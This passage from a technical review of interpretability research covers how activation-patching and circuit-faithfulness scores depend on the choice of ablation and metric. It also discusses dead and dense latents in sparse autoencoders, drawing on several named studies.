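Answer length also matters, because a longer answer usually has a lower total. The clean, corrupted and patched runs all have this offset, so it largely cancels in the normalised effect, but it can still change which answer scores higher. Thavarasa and Sukumar, who count flips, avoided the problem by using only two-token answers, such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog". In Gemma-3-4B, they found the same boundary between layers as with one-token answers.

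Reasoning written out before the answer poses a different problem, because the relevant activations are spread over many tokens. Dura and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve maths word problems with and without written reasoning. They took each head's output at each reasoning token and patched it into the run without reasoning, at the position where the model gives its answer. The right answer's lead differed between the two runs, and they measured what share of that gap the patch closed. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's output and that of the run with reasoning. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it can't become infinite. Using both measures helps because a patch can make the output more like that of the run with reasoning without helping the right number, for example by favouring numbers in general. Patching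 one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so they then patched sets of heads together.

All these methods score a token or an answer that the experimenter chose in advance, so they don't count a correct answer that the model phrases differently. Thavarasa and Sukumar leave free-form answers as an open problem.

### Reward models

A reward model, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training, outputs one number instead of a logit for each token. Nadaf's library patches between a preferred and a less preferred answer to the same prompt and measures the change in the reward. Standard training treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that a person prefers one answer, so this difference can be used like a logit difference. But its scale varies between models. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the average reward gap between the two answers was 4.5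 to 9.4 (Skywork) and 0.02 to 0.10 (ArmoRM), so comparing effects across models requires dividing by the gap.

The reward is a linear function of the final state, so it splits into one contribution per component. The size of these contributions didn't predict the effects of patching. Nadaf ranked the components by contribution and by patching effect on three pairs of answers per model, and the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last MLP contributed 5.60 to the reward, the most of any component, but patching it had almost no effect.

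Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate, but only a final rescaling comes after the last MLP. More likely, this MLP adds about the same amount for both answers, so swapping its activation changes little. Patching the first MLP had the largest effect in that example, changing the reward by 30.31. That is almost five times the average reward gap for that kind of pair, which suggests that the patch disrupted the model instead of just carrying over what made one answer better. Because the model outputs only a single score, there is no total probability to check for such damage.

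## How a circuit's score depends on the test

A circuit is a claim that certain components and connections carry out a task. To test it, the experimenter usually replaces all the activations outside the circuit at once and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. The choices that matter for a single patch also affect this score, and testing a whole circuit adds a few more.

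Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- Granularity is the size of the units, such as layers, attention heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder latents.
- The component type is a node (a unit's whole output), an edge or a path. A path is a whole route from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.
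- The replacement value can be zeros, a mean, another prompt's activation or noise.
- Token positions matter because a circuit may include a head at one token and not at others. The test can respect this or treat all positions alike.
- The direction is either corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one.
- The set is either the circuit itself or its complement, meaning everything outside it.

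Miller and colleagues tabulated seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

| Subject of the study | Units | Replaced | Value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes | Mean | Specific | Ablate the complement |
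| Automated circuit search | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted | All | Ablate the complement |
| Python docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Clean | All | Restore the circuit |
| Year completion | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted | All | Ablate the complement |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted | Specific | Ablate the complement |

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* and its accompanying post of the same title give conflicting descriptions of two of these studies. According to the paper's appendix, the docstring study ablated the circuit's complement, and according to the post, the athletes study used mean ablation. All seven studies differ from one another whichever descriptions are correct.

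Restoring the circuit and ablating its complement are different tests when the experimenter replaces nodes. A restored node sends its clean output to every later component, including along edges that the circuit leaves out.

### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left extra connections intact, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did, so the circuit must be missing something that normally reduces that lead. Miller and colleagues found this result especially concerning because the edge test matches the original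 hypothesis most closely.

Other changes moved the score too:

- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit.
- Prompts that name the indirect object second ("John and Mary … John") scored higher than prompts that name it first.
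- The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the original 87%.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The post suggests that a mean over few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. The same explanation would cover the lower scores under resampling, since a resample is a mean over one prompt. Recall that a random resample changes an activation by an average squared distance of $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the exact mean. For the average of $n$ independent draws, the figure is

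$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is $1.25\sigma^2$ for four prompts and $1.01\sigma^2$ for a hundred. A paper that reports "mean ablation" without the number of prompts therefore omits a detail that affects the score.

The score of the docstring circuit, from a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation, was just as sensitive to the test. In the original node test, the circuit picked the right variable name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept its components only at the token positions the circuit specifies and ablated them elsewhere, so computation at other positions probably matters too.

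In the study of athletes' sports, switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the circuit's accuracy to zero. When every component was ablated, the model scored about 33% with mean ablation, which is chance for three sports, and 0% with resampling. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so resampling added evidence for a wrong answer. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport. Ablating their circuit destroyed performance with both methods, which supports the narrower claim that recall happens there.

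Testing only a circuit's selected edges can raise or lower its score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected edges. For IOI, the extra edges lowered the score. In both cases, they brought the circuit's score closer to the full model's, which was higher than the selected-edge score for copying and lower for IOI.

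### Averaging over prompts

Suppose an experimenter tests a circuit on two prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%, which suggests a good circuit. Averaging the shares gives 137.5%, which suggests a circuit that overshoots. Neither figure shows that the circuit is far off on both prompts.

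Let $M$ be the full model's logit difference on a prompt, $F$ the circuit's and $r = F/M$ the share recovered. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\text{Cov}(r, M)}{\mathbb{E}[M]}$$

Dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's gives the same score as averaging the share recovered on each prompt only if that share is uncorrelated with the size of the full model's preference. For IOI, Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues averaged the shares and got substantially higher scores. The circuit must therefore tend to recover a larger share on prompts where the full model's preference is weaker.

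A reviewer of the IOI paper had already raised the point. According to the post, its authors replied that the order makes no difference because averaging is linear. Their argument holds for differences but not for ratios.

The post calls the average of shares the more natural measure, but a few extreme prompts can distort it. Some IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. In a set of one hundred prompts, a single score of 20,000% adds 200 percentage points to the average. Dividing the averages avoids this problem unless the model's logit differences nearly cancel over the whole dataset. The post constructs such a case, with differences of about +1 and −1, but the average difference on IOI is 3.56.

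Small denominators explain the outliers but probably not the rest of the spread. Even the middle half of the scores covered a wide range, and few scores were close to 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, since otherwise its average may look right only because overshoots and undershoots cancel. The average absolute gap between $F$ and $M$ would reveal this cancellation. In the example, this gap is 0.75, a third of the model's average logit difference.

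### An edge that carries only position

Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation, even when every weight in the model is known. Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of tiny transformers. One of its programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The compiled model uses only one MLP, in the first layer, and one attention head, in the second. An edge runs directly from the input to the head, which uses it only for each token's position. Miller and colleagues ask whether this edge belongs to the circuit.

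Zero ablation deletes the position information and breaks the program, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with one from another input, which has the same token positions. Nothing the head uses has changed, so the edge doesn't count. Mean ablation gives the same result as resampling if the experimenter averages each position separately, but averaging over all positions would erase the position information.

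This affected an evaluation of ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by removing edges whose replacement barely changes the output. Its developers compared ACDC and two other search methods on this program and on one that reverses a sequence. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the true circuit, but all three methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered the true circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and changed the other two methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

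### Is there one correct ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until researchers specify the ablation method. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation suits those who take that step as given. They say that a circuit defined by edges should be tested by ablating edges, and that a circuit with specified token positions needs a test that takes those positions into account. For other choices, such as mean or resample ablation, they think there is often no clearly correct method.

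A commenter on the post replied that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. The commenter would use zero ablation to ask how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and would average the output over all replacements to ask about typical behaviour. That average is $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)]$, where $x$ is the circuit's activations, $y$ is the replacement for everything else and $f$ is the output. Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$ and a single resample computes $f(x, y)$ for one draw of $y$, so the commenter regards both as approximations of the average that take less compute.

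One of the post's authors agreed that the question determines the ablation, and said they had meant this by their claim that the ablation determines the task. But they defended mean ablation, arguing that resampling biases the model towards a particular corrupted output.

The athletes experiment supports the commenter on this point. Resampling gave 0% because each athlete's partner always came from a different sport. If the experimenter had drawn partners at random from an even mix of the three sports, a third would have played the right sport, and the fully ablated model would have scored about 33%, as it did with mean ablation. The bias came from the choice of partners, and an experimenter with a clear question would know whether a partner may share the right answer.

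Another commenter pointed out that "mean ablation" is incomplete without a dataset, and the author conceded this.

A precise question thus rules out most of the alternatives, but not all. Two researchers who agree on $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)]$ may still disagree about whether a score of 150% is better or worse than 90%. Li and Janson would replace the average with the constant that harms performance least. Papers typically claim that a circuit performs a task, which is too vague to determine a single test. Until the claim is narrower, several tests are defensible, and a score from only one of them is weak support for the claim.

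### Statistical tests

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict tests:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt.
- Independence requires that, once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
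- Minimality requires every edge to matter more than edges from random paths added to the circuit.

They tested two compiled circuits, which passed everything, and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit completes a repeated sequence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts where the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
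| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Year completion | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that it fails the test for minimality and that fewer than half of its edges stand out from random ones. They could also remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the year-completion circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

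Despite these failures, the circuits aren't arbitrary. The IOI and year-completion circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction circuit's better results are less informative than they seem, because Shi and colleagues tested it by replacing activations with zeros and tested the other three by replacing them with activations from altered prompts. A circuit also passes the equivalence or independence test when the test doesn't detect a difference, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

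For IOI and year completion, ablating the entire model with activations from altered prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros. A likely reason is that replacing every activation amounts to running the model normally on the altered prompt, where it has little preference between the original names. Replacing only some activations mixes conflicting information from two prompts, which can move the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by.

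### Comparing search methods

Circuit size is another free choice, since a search method usually ranks edges and leaves the experimenter to decide where to stop. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid the choice by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{empty}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{model}} - \text{LD}_{\text{empty}}}$$

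where the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting it can matter a lot. If the model's logit difference is 4, the circuit's is 2 and the empty circuit's is −4, as it might be with mirrored prompts, $f$ is 75%, whereas the formula for IOI would give 50%.

The benchmark reports two numbers. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, they are

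$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers and scores 140% therefore has a better CPR but a worse CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that CMD suits researchers who want the full algorithm behind a behaviour, even an undesirable one.

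Mueller and colleagues fix the altered prompt for each example because they consider it part of the task's definition. This makes scores comparable but favours methods that use the same prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with the benchmark's altered prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with a simplified form of optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the evaluation also uses the altered prompts.

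The order reversed on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On a scale where 1 means that a method ranked every true edge above the others, means scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and the altered prompts 0.73. These differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that the large gap on GPT-2 small mostly reflects the match between search and test.

### More than one circuit can pass

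In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations, which are ways of assigning a logic gate to each neuron that are consistent with its activations. None of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one interpretation.

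The criterion is lenient because a circuit only has to classify noisy versions of four inputs correctly. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so models trained on many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But the last few layers alone of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

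Adding formal criteria doesn't necessarily single out one circuit. Wang and colleagues required theirs to be faithful, minimal and complete, where completeness means that the circuit responds to the loss of components as the full model does. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit that meets all three criteria can contain a smaller one that also meets them.

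Some of the differences between circuits found in language models may be superficial. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 15 times on each of their five models, using copying prompts made of rare, common or mixed tokens. The 75 circuits differed, even between runs on the same kind of prompt. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their analysis, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and they detected the difference with the same analysis.

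Two circuits with different edges may describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness matters less for predicting or controlling the model than for claiming which algorithm it uses. They also show, with XOR circuits, that agreement on the edges wouldn't establish which algorithm it uses.

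### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass tests on its own task even if its units are necessary for everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured this on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consisted of the units whose estimated effects were in the top 10% on at least half of the task's prompts.

Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when the experimenter ablates that task's circuit instead of another task's.

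| Units | Median consistency | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were stable across prompts, but those found for different tasks were interchangeable. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but changed from prompt to prompt. The choice of units explains much of the first result. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is about 24 units. Nearly all the units the method selected were MLPs, so almost any two circuits chosen this way will overlap heavily.

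The last column is a check on the ablation method. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation tests with means over the corrupted prompts and reached the same conclusions. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and 0.86 for neurons. Miller and colleagues found that the ablation method mattered much more, perhaps because they replaced everything outside a circuit, whereas Li and Subramani replaced only the circuit.

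The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. The first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined heads and MLPs. A second way of estimating effects, which changes how gradients pass through the model, gave circuits that shared only 23% with the first method's circuits for the same task.

Sparse autoencoder latents didn't remove the trade-off in Gemma 2 2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. Consistency was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the gain from addition problems. Specificity was about the same, but the latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

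## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

A trained sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, far too many to read one by one. Counting how often each latent fires is a cheap first check. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is above zero, then

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

so the average frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents. With an L0 of 32 and 131,072 latents, the average latent fires once in 4,096 tokens. Some latents never fire and others fire on almost half of all tokens, so researchers plot the histogram of frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

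Bricken and colleagues often saw two humps in this histogram. In one example, the humps were at about one firing in 100,000 tokens and one in 10 million. They could interpret almost all the latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the rarer group, so they considered the rarer group an artefact of training. Gao and colleagues found a single hump with TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small. It was roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale and moved towards lower frequencies as they added latents.

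Nanda repeated the original experiment on another one-layer model and found that more than half of the latents fired less than once in 10,000 tokens. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input, so they were copies of one unexplained direction rather than thousands of rare concepts. When Nanda trained an autoencoder that could not use that direction, a similar group formed around a new one.

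### How long a silence counts as dead

Researchers call a latent dead if it has not fired for a stated number of tokens, and dense if it fires on more than a stated share of them, usually 10%. Suppose a latent fires with probability $p$ on each token, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

| Average firing rate | Silent for 5 million tokens | Silent for 10 million | Silent for 100 million |
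|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million tokens | 0.7% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| Once in 10 million | 61% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 50 million | 90% | 82% | 14% |

A latent usually counts as dead if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens. A working latent that fires on average once in 50 million tokens therefore has an 82% chance of counting as dead. The true chance is probably higher because firings cluster. For example, a document that mentions a rare chemical tends to mention it repeatedly. If a latent averages one firing per 10 million tokens but fires ten times in each document where it fires, it has a 90% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens, compared with 37% in the table.

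Two papers' percentages of dead latents are therefore comparable only if the windows match, and the definitions of "dead" should match too. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained autoencoders on GraphCast, a DeepMind model that keeps a vector for each of 40,962 points on the globe. They first describe "dead" features as a small set that activates on every example and leaves the rest of the dictionary underused. Those features are usually called dense, and the unused remainder dead. For training, they use the ordinary definition of "dead" with a window of 5 million vectors.

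That window covers only 122 snapshots of the globe, or about a month of weather at one snapshot every six hours. If the snapshots arrived in date order, a latent for a winter pattern could count as dead every summer.

### Why latents die

A latent's encoder weights $w$ and offset $b$ give it a value $a = w\cdot(x-c)+b$ before the ReLU. The gradient that trains the encoder weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,(x-c) & \text{if } a > 0 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } a \le 0 \end{cases}$$

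If $a$ is negative on every input, the latent's encoder weights stop changing. The gradient for its decoder column is proportional to $z$, which is zero, so the column stops changing too. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that is never among the $k$ largest stops learning in much the same way. Such a latent can recover only if something outside it changes, such as the shared offset $c$.

The L1 penalty pushes latents towards never firing. It shrinks a latent's best value by $\lambda/2$, so the best value is zero for a latent whose contribution is always smaller than $\lambda/2$. A single large update can also stop a latent from firing on any input. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on the learning rate, the batch size, the number of training steps and how repetitive the data was.

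Another problem with large dictionaries is that a limited number of firings is divided among many latents. With an L0 of 32, 10 million tokens produce 320 million firings, which is an average of 20 for each of 16 million latents. Real frequencies are very uneven, so many latents will fire far fewer than 20 times.

### Three remedies

Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead latents, a method called resampling. They did this four times, at 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps of a run of 1 million steps:

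1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, which is about 100 million activations.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss, so an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. Point the latent's encoder and decoder in the direction of that input. Make the encoder vector only a fifth as long as the average live one, and set the offset to zero.
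5. Clear the optimiser's running averages for the changed weights.

The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire weakly at first, which limits the disruption. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. Resampling also erases whatever the latent had learned. With a window of 100 million activations, a latent that fires on average once in 50 million has about a 13% chance of being overwritten at each check.

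A simpler remedy is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out reading and writing the same direction. Training is then free to move them apart. The likely reason this helps is visible in the squared error. If $e$ is the error that remains and a latent adds $z$ times its direction $d$, which has length one, the new squared error is

$$\|e\|^2 - 2z\,(d\cdot e) + z^2$$

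A small $z$ reduces the error only if $d\cdot e$ is positive. At the start of training, $e$ is roughly $x - c$, so a latent whose encoder direction matches $d$ fires when adding $d$ reduces the error. If the encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, firing increases the error about half the time, and training lowers the latent's values.

Gao and colleagues combined this initialisation with an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents a gradient throughout training. Latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens count as dead. On each input, the experimenter computes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the normal reconstruction, takes the dead latents with the highest values (typically 512 of them), and uses only those to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

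$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The extra term trains the dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct, and increases training compute by about 10%. It has the same drawback as resampling for very rare features, though less severely. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens counts as dead 82% of the time, and during that time the auxiliary loss can train it to represent something else. Gao and colleagues therefore treat one firing in 10 million tokens as roughly the lowest frequency their training allows.

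Without either remedy, up to 90% of latents died in their tests of 2-million-latent autoencoders on GPT-2 small. With both, only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give useful figures for comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, and counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

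| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 12 million |

Increasing the dictionary size eightfold, from 4.2 million to 33.6 million latents, increased the number of live latents only about fourfold. Gao and colleagues had around 15 million live latents in a dictionary half the size of the larger one. The language models and training data were different, so AuxK may not explain the whole difference. In the same paper by Gao and colleagues, smaller ReLU baselines trained on GPT-2 with resampling had as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer.

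Dead latents are harder to revive in sparser autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette used the same auxiliary loss with $k$ between 16 and 256, and found that runs with lower $k$ needed much more data to revive latents. In some of the sparsest runs, part of the dictionary was still dead at the end of training.

### Feature starvation

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that these remedies treat a symptom. They accept that dead latents get no gradient but trace the problem to dictionaries in which many directions are similar.

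For any fixed dictionary and L1 penalty, each input has a best set of latent values, which a slow iterative algorithm could find. The encoder has to predict those values in one step, with one matrix and a ReLU. This is hard when a small change in the input requires a large change in them.

Two decoder directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart. If the input equals one of them and the penalty is small, the best solution sets that direction's latent to almost 1 and the other latent to 0. Moving the input from one direction to the other therefore moves the solution by about 1.4, ten times as far as the input moved. A simple encoder may never learn to make that switch, and one of the two latents can end up unused.

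Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, adds a penalty on the squares of the latents' values. Two latents at 0.5 have squares that add up to 0.5, while one latent at 1 has a square of 1, so the penalty favours sharing work between similar latents. The method also gives each latent its own L1 weight, which depends on the latent's recent average value $\bar{h}_i$ compared with that of the most active latents, $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$:

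$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i}\right)^{\gamma}$$

In the Llama experiment below, $\gamma$ was 0.5 and the weights were kept between 0.01 and 10, so a latent with 1% of the reference activity gets ten times the normal penalty. One passage in the paper attributes the results to heavier penalties on highly active latents, but the formula penalizes those latents less. Taken alone, this weighting should make rare latents more likely to die, which is why Chaudhry and colleagues delay it at the start of training. If the method revives latents, the squared penalty is the more likely cause.

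They compared it with TopK on Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072.

| Model and approximate L0 | TopK dead | TopK explained variance | Elastic net dead | Elastic net explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 16 | 2.3% | 68.0% | 6.6% | 63.2% |
| Pythia, 32 | 13.9% | 76.0% | 1.3% | 71.9% |
| Pythia, 128 | 12.0% | 90.4% | 3.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama, 32 | 88.0% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 19.9% |
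| Llama, 64 | 80.2% | 58.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama, 128 | 80.3% | 65.6% | 39.3% | 46.9% |

The elastic net had fewer dead latents in every case but one, and lower explained variance in every case. TopK ran without its usual auxiliary loss, so the table doesn't show that the new method beats standard practice. The Llama runs were also short, at about 400 million tokens.

Their best evidence for the geometric explanation comes from synthetic data, where they could vary the similarity of the true directions and hold everything else fixed. With unrelated directions, all the methods worked reasonably well. At an expected similarity of about 0.9 and an L0 of 16, TopK ended with 97.7% of its latents dead, compared with 40.9% for the elastic net. Similarity clearly matters, but it can't explain every dead latent. Chaudhry and colleagues concede that many latents stay inactive in the 8-billion-parameter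 model even with their method, and suggest that training was too short to include inputs that would activate very specialised latents.

### Are revived latents useful?

A low share of dead latents doesn't show that the live ones are any good. In the Llama run with an L0 of about 32, the elastic net had almost four times as many live latents as TopK (about 58,000 against 16,000) but explained less than half as much of the variance. Chaudhry and colleagues leave the question of whether people can interpret the extra latents to future work.

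The evidence for the older remedies is better. Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents in the frequent, mostly interpretable group. Gao and colleagues found that leaving latents dead made the reconstruction substantially worse. But a revived latent can improve reconstruction without representing anything. The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to predict the remaining error, and Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the variation in activations is unstructured noise, so a latent could come alive and lower the error by fitting a little of that noise.

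Synthetic data gives another reason for doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on data built from known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, all of them among the most frequent. If language models are similar, a rare latent is much less likely than a common one to match a real feature, whether or not a remedy revived it. Real activations may be easier or harder than the synthetic ones, so the 9% isn't a reliable estimate for language models.

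### The case against dense latents

The latents at the other end of the histogram fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which conflicts with the method's assumption that features are rare. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders tend to have more of these latents than the earlier gated autoencoders. These latents are often hard to interpret from the text they fire on.

Gao and colleagues describe one way dense latents can be a fault. If $k$ is close to the number of dimensions in the activation, an autoencoder can do well by learning the $k$ directions with the most variance and using them all the time, much as principal component analysis does. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, they saw signs of this at $k = 256$ and clear cases at $k = 512$. The latents were noticeably less interpretable there. Many dense latents therefore suggest that L0 may be too high.

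At more ordinary settings, a few dense latents kept reappearing in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier in the text. A third marked the first token, and a fourth responded to repetitive text such as lists of dates. The strongest activations made sense, but the weaker activations of the first-token and repetition latents mostly looked random.

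Gao and colleagues also noticed that some dense latents had a partner with almost exactly the opposite decoder direction. They conjectured that this was a failure of optimisation in which one latent cancels the other's false activations.

### The case that dense latents are real

A pair of opposite latents also has a harmless explanation. Suppose the model stores a quantity, such as how far into the text it is, as a number between −3 and 3 along a direction $d$. A latent can't be negative, so representing the whole range takes two latents. One fires on positive values and writes $d$, and the other fires on negative values and writes $-d$. Each fires on about half of all tokens, and they never fire together.

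Two latents can cancel each other only if both fire on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite partner, and that the two never fire together. This is evidence against cancellation, at least in the autoencoders it examined.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured how widespread the pairs are. They gave each latent $i$ the score

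$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $w$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 if some other latent is nearly opposite in both. Two near-copies would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

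Their main experiment tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma, the last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had very few dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

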